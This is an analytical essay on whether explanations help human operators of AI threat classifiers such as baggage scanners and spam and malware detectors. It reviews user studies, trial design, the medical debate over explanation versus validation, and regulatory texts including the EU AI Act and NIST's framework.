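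*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) shows that testing a classifier alone can overstate or understate how much people detect when they use it. In one experiment, factory workers at Siemens inspected images of electronic products for defects. The classifier alone detected 92.9% of the defective products, but workers who saw its scores detected only 82.0%, so they must have overruled some of its correct detections. In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. The classifier alone detected 71.4% of the X-rays with lesions, while radiologists who saw its scores detected 90.4%.

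### Sandia's spam experiment

Smith and colleagues also ran three user studies for the Sandia report that contains the fidelity experiments with known equations. In one, 200 people recruited online sorted 80 emails into spam and not spam. They saw the sender, the subject line, whether the email had a link, attachment or photo, and a classifier's verdict. For four-fifths of the emails, they also saw the three or seven most important features with their SHAP values, as a table or a graph. The classifier was right 50% of the time for one group and 88% of the time for the other.

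The explanations made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. People with the weaker classifier were right 57% of the time without an explanation and 57% to 58% with one. People with the better classifier were right 73% of the time without one and 72% to 74% with one, although they could have scored 88% by always following the classifier.

In three of the four formats, explanations from the better classifier also made people less likely to notice spam that it had missed. This is the report's experimental evidence that explanations can persuade people to accept wrong outputs, and it is fairly thin. Each participant saw only one missed spam email per format, and the effect appeared in follow-up tests on one of several error types. The researchers also created the wrong verdicts by reversing correct ones without changing the explanations, so the experiment did not test explanations of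 real mistakes. The report's abstract extends the warning to false alarms, but the experiment found the effect only for misses.

The two groups' average trust scores were 29.4 and 29.2 out of 40, although one classifier was no better than random guessing. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover how poor that classifier was. Participants with high trust scores didn't follow the classifier significantly more often than those with low scores.

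### Explanations at a working security centre

Smith and colleagues then added an explanation tool to the software that cybersecurity analysts used to investigate possible malware. They recorded what the analysts did for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The analysts escalated 17 of 2,834 alerts for further investigation. They opened the existing explanation display in 2 of the 9 cases before the change, and the new tool in 2 of the 8 cases after it.

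Some of the reasons were practical. The tool was outside the analysts' main dashboard, and some of them had missed the training session. But the researchers concluded that they had also been wrong to assume that understanding the classifier would help. Analysts could look at the suspicious file and at the results of other detectors, which often contradicted each other. Studying why one detector had flagged a file was not necessarily the fastest way to decide, and checking the classifier wasn't part of the analysts' normal work.

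The analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 cases where it gave a definite verdict. This doesn't show that they relied on it appropriately, because the study had no independent record of which verdicts were right. The only one of the 11 analysts who answered the survey strongly agreed that the explanation helped them understand how the model works, but strongly disagreed that it showed how accurate the model is.

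Finally, the researchers interviewed the three people who maintained the centre's classifier. Maintainers look for wrong predictions and unusual cases, work out the right answers, and decide which cases to add to the training data. They thought explanations could help with this work, for example by helping them find similar cases or think of new features. But all three complained that the tool didn't show how confident the classifier was. In another example of missing information, the tool showed that the word "here" in a PDF pushed the verdict towards "malicious", but not whether the word appeared unusually often or rarely.

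The report concludes that developers and maintainers find explanations more useful than analysts do. This conclusion rests on interviews with three people, and nobody measured whether explanations improved a model. It is still plausible, because maintainers look for faults in the model while analysts look for malware. Bhusal and colleagues also asked security experts to assess explanation methods and found that the methods had very poor usability.

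### Red frames on baggage scans

In baggage screening, the most informative experiment would compare screeners working with no aid, an alarm alone, an alarm with a marked region, and an alarm with a fuller explanation. The available experiments make only some of these comparisons.

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of marked regions with 112 professional screeners at an international airport, 99 of whom were included in the analysis. The screeners searched 534 X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives, and about a quarter of the images contained one. A simulated explosives detector put red frames around 48 of the 64 bombs and another 32 around harmless objects. These wrong frames were all in harmless bags for one group of screeners, all in bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for a second group,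 and split evenly between the two for a third.

Screeners accepted correct frames far more often than wrong ones. In every group, they found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. The detector had marked only 75%, so the screeners must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed.

The groups that had wrong frames in bags with weapons missed about 8 percentage points more knives. In these groups, most knife images had a misplaced frame no more than half the time, so the loss on the affected images was presumably larger. A screener can correctly reject a frame around a bottle and still miss a knife elsewhere in the bag, perhaps because the frame drew attention away from it. Counting only responses to alarms would record this as appropriate reliance. In their summary of the study, *Effects of False Alarms and Miscues of Explosive Detection Systems*, Hügli and Schwaninger (2025) therefore recommend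 telling screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm.

Every group saw frames, so the experiment can't show whether a frame is better than a plain alarm or no aid. The alarms were also unusually reliable, with 60% correct, compared with one in 2,100 in the earlier base-rate example. The researchers expect misplaced frames to do more harm when threats are rare. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of screeners with and without automatic marking of knives and guns, but CASRA had not finished analysing the data when it announced the study.

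More information can make performance worse. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) asked 18 students to search bags at a simulated subway checkpoint with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. One version of the aid marked suspicious items and displayed either "Danger" or "Safe". Another added two messages that indicated lower confidence. Zhou measured performance by d′, the number of standard deviations between the bell curves for harmless and dangerous bags (3.7 in the earlier illustration).

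The most reliable aid had a d′ of 2.56 on its own. Students did about 11% better than that with the two-message version, but their d′ fell to 1.87 with four messages. This is weak evidence because there were only six students at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded one person for being less accurate than the aid, which favours the students in any comparison with the aid. The results don't separate correct alarms from wrong ones.

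### Heatmaps after correct and wrong outputs

Senoner and colleagues separated the effect of the explanation from that of the classifier's score. In both experiments, some participants saw only the score, and others also saw a heatmap of the regions behind it.

| Participants | Response | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Followed correct outputs | 93.5% | 98.6% |
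| Factory workers | Overruled wrong outputs | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists | Followed correct outputs | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists | Overruled wrong outputs | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, the heatmap helped workers both when the classifier was right and when it was wrong. Workers who had it detected 93.0% of defects, about the same as the classifier alone, and took no longer over each image. Radiologists with the heatmap followed the classifier more often, whether it was right or wrong. They were more accurate overall, but they detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions either way. Their gain came from fewer false alarms, which the published averages imply fell from about 32% to 23% of the X-rays without lesions.

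Hatherley and colleagues quote the study's claim that explanations made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That is true of the factory workers but not of the radiologists. One possible reason is that the factory workers could compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product. The radiologists had no such picture, and neither does an officer looking at a suitcase.

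An older medical trial tested explanations of deliberately biased models. In 2022 and early 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. PSNet reports that the clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased predictions lowered accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. Predictions from a standard model with explanations raised it by over four.

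The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points. An explanation can accurately reveal a fault without leading the person who sees it to reject the output.

Later medical evidence is also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a prediction and a gradient map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Outside medicine, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation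 Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, 2024) reports an experiment with 274 people in which the effect of explanation style on reliance depended on the difficulty of the task and how well the person did.

### When an explanation makes every alarm more convincing

In the earlier example of a million bags with ten threats, the classifier raises 9.5 real alarms and about 20,000 false ones. Suppose officers see only the bags that triggered an alarm. Without an explanation, they accept 85% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, and send those bags for a search. An explanation raises both figures by 10 percentage points because it makes every alarm look more convincing.

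| Result per million bags | Alarm alone | Alarm with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms accepted | 85% | 95% |
| False alarms accepted | 5% | 15% |
| Threats found | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Threats missed | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Bags searched | 1,008 | 3,009 |

The pair now misses about one fewer threat but makes 2,000 more searches. The officers are no better at telling real alarms from false ones, and their d′ for that task is 2.68 in both columns. The explanation has had the same effect as telling them to search on weaker evidence.

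The effect reverses for bags that did not alarm. If officers also reviewed those bags, an explanation that made the verdict "harmless" more convincing would lead them to miss more threats.

In this example, the mix of alarms in a trial would determine whether the explanation seemed to help. The table gives the share of alarms that officers handle correctly, by accepting real ones or rejecting false ones:

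| Alarms in the trial | Alarm alone | Alarm with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All real | 85% | 95% |
| Half real, half false | 90% | 90% |
| One in 2,100 real | 95% | 85% |

Researchers could correctly calculate an improvement, no effect or a decline, depending on which cases they use. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study that used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Such a study can't show whether explanations improved people's judgement or made them more willing to agree with the AI.

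### What a fair trial needs

A fair trial would randomly assign trained officers to work with no aid, an alarm alone, an alarm with a marked region, or an alarm with a fuller explanation. The alarms should be the same in all the aided groups, so that only the display differs. Another group should see explanations that look genuine but highlight arbitrary regions. If officers do just as well with those, the content of the real explanations isn't helping them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which doctors saw scrambled explanations without being told they were scrambled.

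The images should include real alarms, false alarms, threats that the classifier missed, and threats in bags where it marked something else. In research on visual search for nuclear safeguards, Sandia National Laboratories found that some types of classifier error harm people's performance more than others. The errors should be ones the classifier actually made, so that each comes with the explanation it would have in use. The trial will need far more threats than an airport sees, so researchers should report the rates for each kind of case separately and combine them using a realistic base rate. The rarity of threats may also change how officers behave, which researchers can check only during normal work, through covert tests or inserted threat images.

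The main results should be the time per bag and the detection probability and false alarm rate of the officer and classifier together. Trust scores can't substitute for any of these. Asking officers for a decision before they see the alarm would let researchers calculate RAIR and RSR, but it would make officers examine each bag more carefully than they might at a checkpoint. Researchers can avoid that problem by using a separate group of officers without the aid for comparison.

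At the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 140 independent decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 85% to 95% in the share of real alarms that officers accept. Decisions by the same officer are not independent, so the trial needs more of them. If each officer judges 30 real alarms and the correlation between their decisions is 0.1, each group needs about 550 decisions, which takes 19 officers. Missed threats and false alarms need separate calculations.

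The trial should also last long enough for the novelty to wear off, and record whether officers look at the explanations. If officers can choose whether to open one, a fair trial should compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not. Officers may open explanations mainly for difficult bags, so comparing only those bags with the other group's could make a useful explanation look harmful.

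## Whether deployment should require explanation, validation or both

A fair trial could show that explanations help officers, which would give an airport a good reason to buy them. But it wouldn't settle whether a regulator should refuse to approve a system that has none. Most of the debate on that question has been in medicine. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reduces it to two claims. Under the Explanation View, a clinician may act on a black box's output only if there is an account of why the system produced it. The Validation View allows a clinician to use any system that has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and devices.

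Under both views, an explanation alone is not enough to justify deployment. The views differ only on whether to deploy a system that has passed its tests but comes without an explanation, such as a certified baggage classifier with no overlay.

### The case for validation alone

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to achieve the goals of trust, transparency and less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to those goals, and caution against making explainability a requirement. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes their comparison with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which randomised trials have shown to be safe and effective even though scientists still disagree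 about how it works. Ghassemi and colleagues want AI systems to be tested similarly, on "as many diverse and distinct populations as possible".

This position concerns only current methods, and it allows for using explanations to find faults. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems.

The comparison with drugs is the weak point of the argument for requiring only validation. A tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, and most people's bodies respond to it in similar ways, so trial results carry over fairly well, but a classifier's error rates depend on the scanner, the luggage and the software version. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that drug trials often have unrepresentative populations and go out of date. They also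 point out that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the users have to control the ways the machines can fail.

A supporter of validation can reply that these are reasons to validate at more sites and after every update. That works if test cases are available, but in threat detection they are often scarce.

### When there are too few threats to test

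Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, works on detecting nuclear weapons activity. According to its *Explainable AI* (2021), in national security "it's not good enough to know that a system works". Mark Greaves, a scientist there, says this is because data on weapons programmes are so sparse that training leaves gaps. The system must therefore explain its conclusions so that people can check them and fill the gaps with their own expertise. The laboratory's staff know, for example, how plants process plutonium and what isotope ratios result.

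Experts can use an explanation to catch a system's mistakes only if the explanation accurately describes the model and their knowledge covers the case. Sparse data make both conditions harder to check. If there are too few known cases to measure how often the system is wrong, there are also too few to measure how often experts catch its mistakes.

The argument for requiring explanations is stronger when an explanation leads an expert to evidence that doesn't depend on the model. If an overlay marks a peak in a gamma-ray spectrum, an analyst can measure the peak and identify the isotope. The conclusion then depends on the measurement, so it no longer matters much whether the overlay was faithful to the model. Analysts can check a handful of alarms this way, but doing so doesn't reveal activity the system failed to flag.

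Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want regulators to rely on explanations as well as performance tests, a change they describe as moving from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare explanation to a structural inspection and propose three parts. Experts would check explanations against known physics, engineers would track how explanations change in unusual conditions, and inconsistent attributions would be treated as a sign that the model is uncertain. They argue that a model that has learned the real mechanism is more likely to cope with rare events missing from the tests.

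That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the article is a perspective piece and reports no case in which such an inspection predicted failures that testing had missed. The radar networks that received only the vehicle and the ground beside it would probably have passed such an inspection, although they were wrong 69% of the time in new scenes. Vinuesa and colleagues also warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation themselves, so a regulator who followed their advice would have to validate both the classifier and its explanations.

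### Explanation as a guard against losing control

Cinà and colleagues agree that explanation can't replace validation, but they still argue for explanation because AI differs from other medical interventions. Hospitals can adopt it very quickly and widely, it may lose reliability when its inputs change, and it may work worse for some groups or rely on spurious correlations. They conclude that AI needs closer oversight than other interventions, and that people can't oversee a system without some understanding of why it acts as it does. Without that understanding, they argue, clinicians would just carry out whatever somebody else had proved effective.

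They concede that a highlighted kidney in a scan doesn't show that the model recognised a kidney, because single pixels have no meaning on their own. Entries in a health record have a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction. Similarly, in screening, an engineer can assess "density" as a reason for an alarm more easily than a coloured patch on a two-dimensional X-ray image, provided the explanation also includes its reference.

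The trouble with the argument is that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. A head teacher who switches off a gun detector controls it without understanding it. A biased model made clinicians less accurate, and most of that harm remained even when explanations revealed the model's fault. Operators need the authority to overrule a system, time to do so and some sign that it is going wrong. An explanation can sometimes provide that sign, but so can a covert test or a sudden change in the number of alarms.

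The argument therefore supports oversight better than it supports a rule requiring an explanation for every system's outputs. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanation methods may not be mature enough for hard requirements, and instead suggest guidelines under which developers would choose a technique and justify their choice.

A strict rule might also reduce accuracy by pushing developers towards simpler models. The philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a more accurate system doesn't always lead to better outcomes, because outcomes also depend on how people respond to it. Suppose a black box detects 95% of threats and officers accept 85% of its correct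 alarms, while a readable model detects 90% and officers accept 95%. Officers then catch 81% of threats with the black box and 86% with the readable model. If the false alarms are no worse, the airport should buy the less accurate classifier. But the airport would discover this by testing the officers and the classifier together, so the reply is an argument for better validation.

### Whether a track record justifies belief

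Philosophers have asked whether anybody is entitled to believe an opaque system merely because it is usually right. Computational reliabilism is a theory that answers yes, given good evidence of reliability. It adapts an older idea, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medical AI. The evidence comes from four sources:

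- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is merely an artefact of how somebody built the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, now sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, computer-based scientific practice and the social construction of reliability.

Durán and Jongsma reject explanation as an alternative foundation because an explanation tool is another opaque algorithm. They argue that anyone who doubts the classifier has the same grounds to doubt the tool. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an analyst can test the tool from outside, for example by hiding the regions it highlights, and a reliabilist should accept a good record in such tests as a reason to believe it. Durán and Jongsma also later list transparency as a further indicator of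 reliability. They call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory doesn't require it.

A more serious difficulty is that the theory counts a system as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. When threats are rare, a system can meet that standard by never raising an alarm, and a good detector can be right about nearly every bag it clears but wrong in nearly all its alarms. Anyone applying the theory to screening therefore has to judge alarms and clearances separately.

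Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, likewise complain that the theory sets no threshold. They argue that the required rate should depend on the moral stakes, and that false positives and false negatives should be considered separately. They also think reliability belongs to the person and the system together. In one of their examples, police use a robot to explore a suspected bomb laboratory. When its screen reads "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while somebody who knows the software will be more careful. Since few users can investigate a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt expect most to depend on independent certification.

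Durán and Jongsma argue that justified belief in an algorithm's result is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient. In their example, a trustworthy algorithm reports a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Baggage screening suggests that justified belief isn't always necessary. An officer is right to search a flagged suitcase even though the officer should believe it is harmless. Durán and Jongsma's claim holds here only if the output means "check this bag" rather than "this bag holds a threat".

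Durán's later work warns that a classifier can score well on a test and still be unreliable. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people. It had an AUC of 0.954, meaning that a random photograph of a criminal had a 95.4% chance of getting a higher score than a random photograph of somebody else. Durán describes the network as being right about 95% of the time, but that is accuracy, a different quantity. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, partly because developers can obtain high accuracy by selecting data and tuning settings. A shortcut could also produce the same score, as with the radar networks that recognised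 vehicles from the grass.

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that past accuracy alone can never justify believing that a network is reliable. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on tests but behave differently in use. Real data also contain too many kinds of unusual cases for any test to include them all. Because the networks are opaque, scientists can rarely tell in advance when one will fail.

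The objection is weaker against a claim with stated conditions. If the test bags are a random sample of the luggage that the system will screen, each kind of unusual bag is as likely to appear in the test as in use, and the confidence bound on the average error rate holds however many kinds there are. Such sampling usually works for measuring false alarms but fails for misses, because nobody can draw a random sample of future bombs, and an attacker may look for a case that the test left out.

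Duede also concedes that opacity stops mattering where people can verify an output independently. Officers verify an alarm by opening the suitcase, but nobody checks the suitcases that the classifier clears. An explanation would answer the objection only if it showed where the classifier will miss threats, and attributions have not reliably shown this.

### Contesting a search, assigning responsibility and repairing faults

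Some reasons for wanting explanations would remain even if a system's error rates were known exactly. Holm gives one from medicine, where doctors and patients are supposed to decide together. If an AI system recommends a double mastectomy, the patient can't weigh her options properly unless someone can tell her why, even if the system is very accurate. Holm limits the argument to shared decisions and accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a validated system. A passenger doesn't share in the decision to search a suitcase, so this reason hardly applies at an airport.

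A passenger or student may still want to contest a search or detention. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard distinguish an explanation, which describes why somebody reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement was a good one. The person searched has a claim to a justification. When a student's crisps set off a gun alert near Baltimore, an overlay marking his hand in the image would have explained the alert. To challenge what happened, he would need the image itself, the time officials cancelled the alert, the name of whoever called the police anyway, and the share of such alerts that are correct. If he suspected that the software treated some groups worse than others, he would also need the false alarm rate for each group.

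Accountability doesn't obviously require understanding how a model works. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues caution against requiring post-hoc explanations of black-box systems. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they doubt that such explanations can support accountability, because the black box still makes the decision and the explanation gives people only "ersatz understanding" of it.

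Investigators need to know what caused an error. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* lists model design, local installation, changes in the data and the user's actions as possible sources. It calls for defined oversight, incident reviews and audit logs that record software versions. For baggage screening, that means storing the scan, the software version, the threshold, the score and the officer's decision. Such a record would also allow the replays that Bailey recommends in his HSToday column.

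The strongest argument for explanation is that it helps with repairing faults, since an error rate doesn't show what to change. This is a reason for manufacturers to have explanation tools, but it doesn't require an overlay on the officer's screen.

### What official texts ask for

Official texts mostly treat explanation and performance separately. These texts include the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US standards institute NIST, the EU's AI Act (2024), and the second edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning (2024). Airport screening equipment has its own certification schemes.

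| Text | Status | Performance | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Show that the system is valid and reliable | A separate characteristic, with its own recommended actions |
| EU AI Act | Law; most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with declared metrics | Outputs that users can interpret; explanations for some affected people |
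| EASA guidance | Guidance, with formal rules in preparation | Evidence about data, training and tests for stated operating conditions | Separate objectives for engineers and investigators, and for operators |
| Airport screening certification | Required before use | Measured detection and false alarms | None in the published requirements |

The NIST framework treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, so a good explanation can't make up for a lack of either. The framework sets no numerical limits and leaves each organisation to decide how to balance the characteristics.

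The AI Act covers accuracy in Article 15 and transparency in Article 13. Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, and that the instructions state the tested level of accuracy, but it doesn't require a heatmap for every output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to override it and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as certain systems in policing and border control, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

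These duties don't apply directly to airport scanners. As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves security equipment to aviation security law and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes the technical rules. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system, but only for listed uses, which don't include baggage screening.

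EASA's guidance covers aircraft, air traffic control and related systems, not luggage, but it usefully separates explanations by user. Engineers and accident investigators need enough detail to analyse the model, while pilots and controllers need relevant information in time to act on it. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

Certification of airport screening equipment comes closest to the Validation View. US law bases certification of explosive detection equipment on tests of whether it can detect, in realistic operating conditions, the types and amounts of explosive likely to destroy an aircraft. In Europe, test centres measure equipment against common performance standards under a process run by the European Civil Aviation Conference. The detailed standards are secret, so they may include software requirements that outsiders can't see.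 This kind of certification uses the right kind of evidence, but the US trace detectors that later failed their requirements showed that passing before installation doesn't guarantee performance in use.

### An assurance case for a baggage classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* gives a good rule for building one, which is not to substitute evidence of one property for evidence of another. It distinguishes predictive performance, plausibility, faithfulness, users' comprehension and benefit to patients.

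Suppose the main claim is that version 4.2 of a classifier, on scanner model X with a fixed threshold, is acceptable for screening checked bags at one airport until its next review. It needs at least the following support:

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Where explanation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The team has looked for the main ways in which the system could fail | Expert review, incident records, attacks by a red team | Finding hazards, such as reliance on a baggage tag |
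| It detects at least 95% of each type of threat | Hits and misses on independent threats | Choosing extra test cases |
| It alarms on no more than 2% of harmless bags | False alarms on the airport's own luggage | Sorting false alarms by likely cause |
| The tests resemble operation | Samples of local bags, tests on other scanners and at other sites | Suggesting which differences might matter |
| Officers and the classifier together meet the required rates | A trial with trained officers and realistic errors | Part of the display under test |
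| Performance lasts | Covert tests, monitoring, recertification | Diagnosing failures |
| People can investigate and contest decisions | Stored scans, version logs, a working appeals process | One item in the record |

For example, an overlay might suggest that the classifier responds to a tag used in the laboratory. The engineers scan 500 harmless bags with an ordinary tag, then scan them again with the suspect tag. The number of alarms rises from 10 to 90. They retrain the model without the tag, repeat the comparison and then measure detection again on threats not used in development. The overlay belongs in the file as the reason for the experiment, but the claim about detection rests only on the counts from the final test.

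Results from test cases that engineers choose with the help of explanations should be reported separately. Suppose the system misses 3 of 300 threats drawn at random from the agreed threat set, then misses 20 of another 100 that the team picked because their explanation overlays looked wrong. Pooling the results gives a detection rate of 94%, which doesn't apply to any real mix of threats. The random sample alone supports a detection probability of at least 0.97, with 95% confidence. The 20 misses still matter because a smuggler could choose exactly those threats, so the team should report them as a known weakness and perhaps limit the system's use.

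Sandia has proposed a scale for judging the work done to explain a model. Goode and colleagues base it on a 2007 scheme for assessing computer simulations. A project must reach a higher level when an error would have worse consequences or when the decision depends more on the model.

| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for using a black box | Not required | Partial | Required | Rigorous |
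| Explanations | None | Some | Applied and assessed | Comprehensively applied and assessed |
| Review | Judgement only | Informal, internal | Formal, internal, independent | External, independent |
| Assumptions that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships | Relied on | Many strong ones | Some | No significant ones |

A classifier that clears bags without a human check would presumably belong at level 3. The scale measures whether a team's work meets each requirement but doesn't prescribe a method, which is close to what Cinà and colleagues suggest for medicine. It also requires teams to assess their explanations as well as produce them, which most official texts do not state explicitly.

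None of the four elements is an error rate, because the scale is meant to be one part of a wider credibility assessment. A project could reach level 3 with a classifier that misses half of all threats. The first element involves performance indirectly, since a team can hardly justify preferring a black box rigorously without testing it against a simpler model. A large image network probably can't meet the last element, because making no significant assumptions about what the network uses would require the team to rule out shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Goode and colleagues present the levels as work in progress and acknowledge that the field has no agreed standards for explainability yet.
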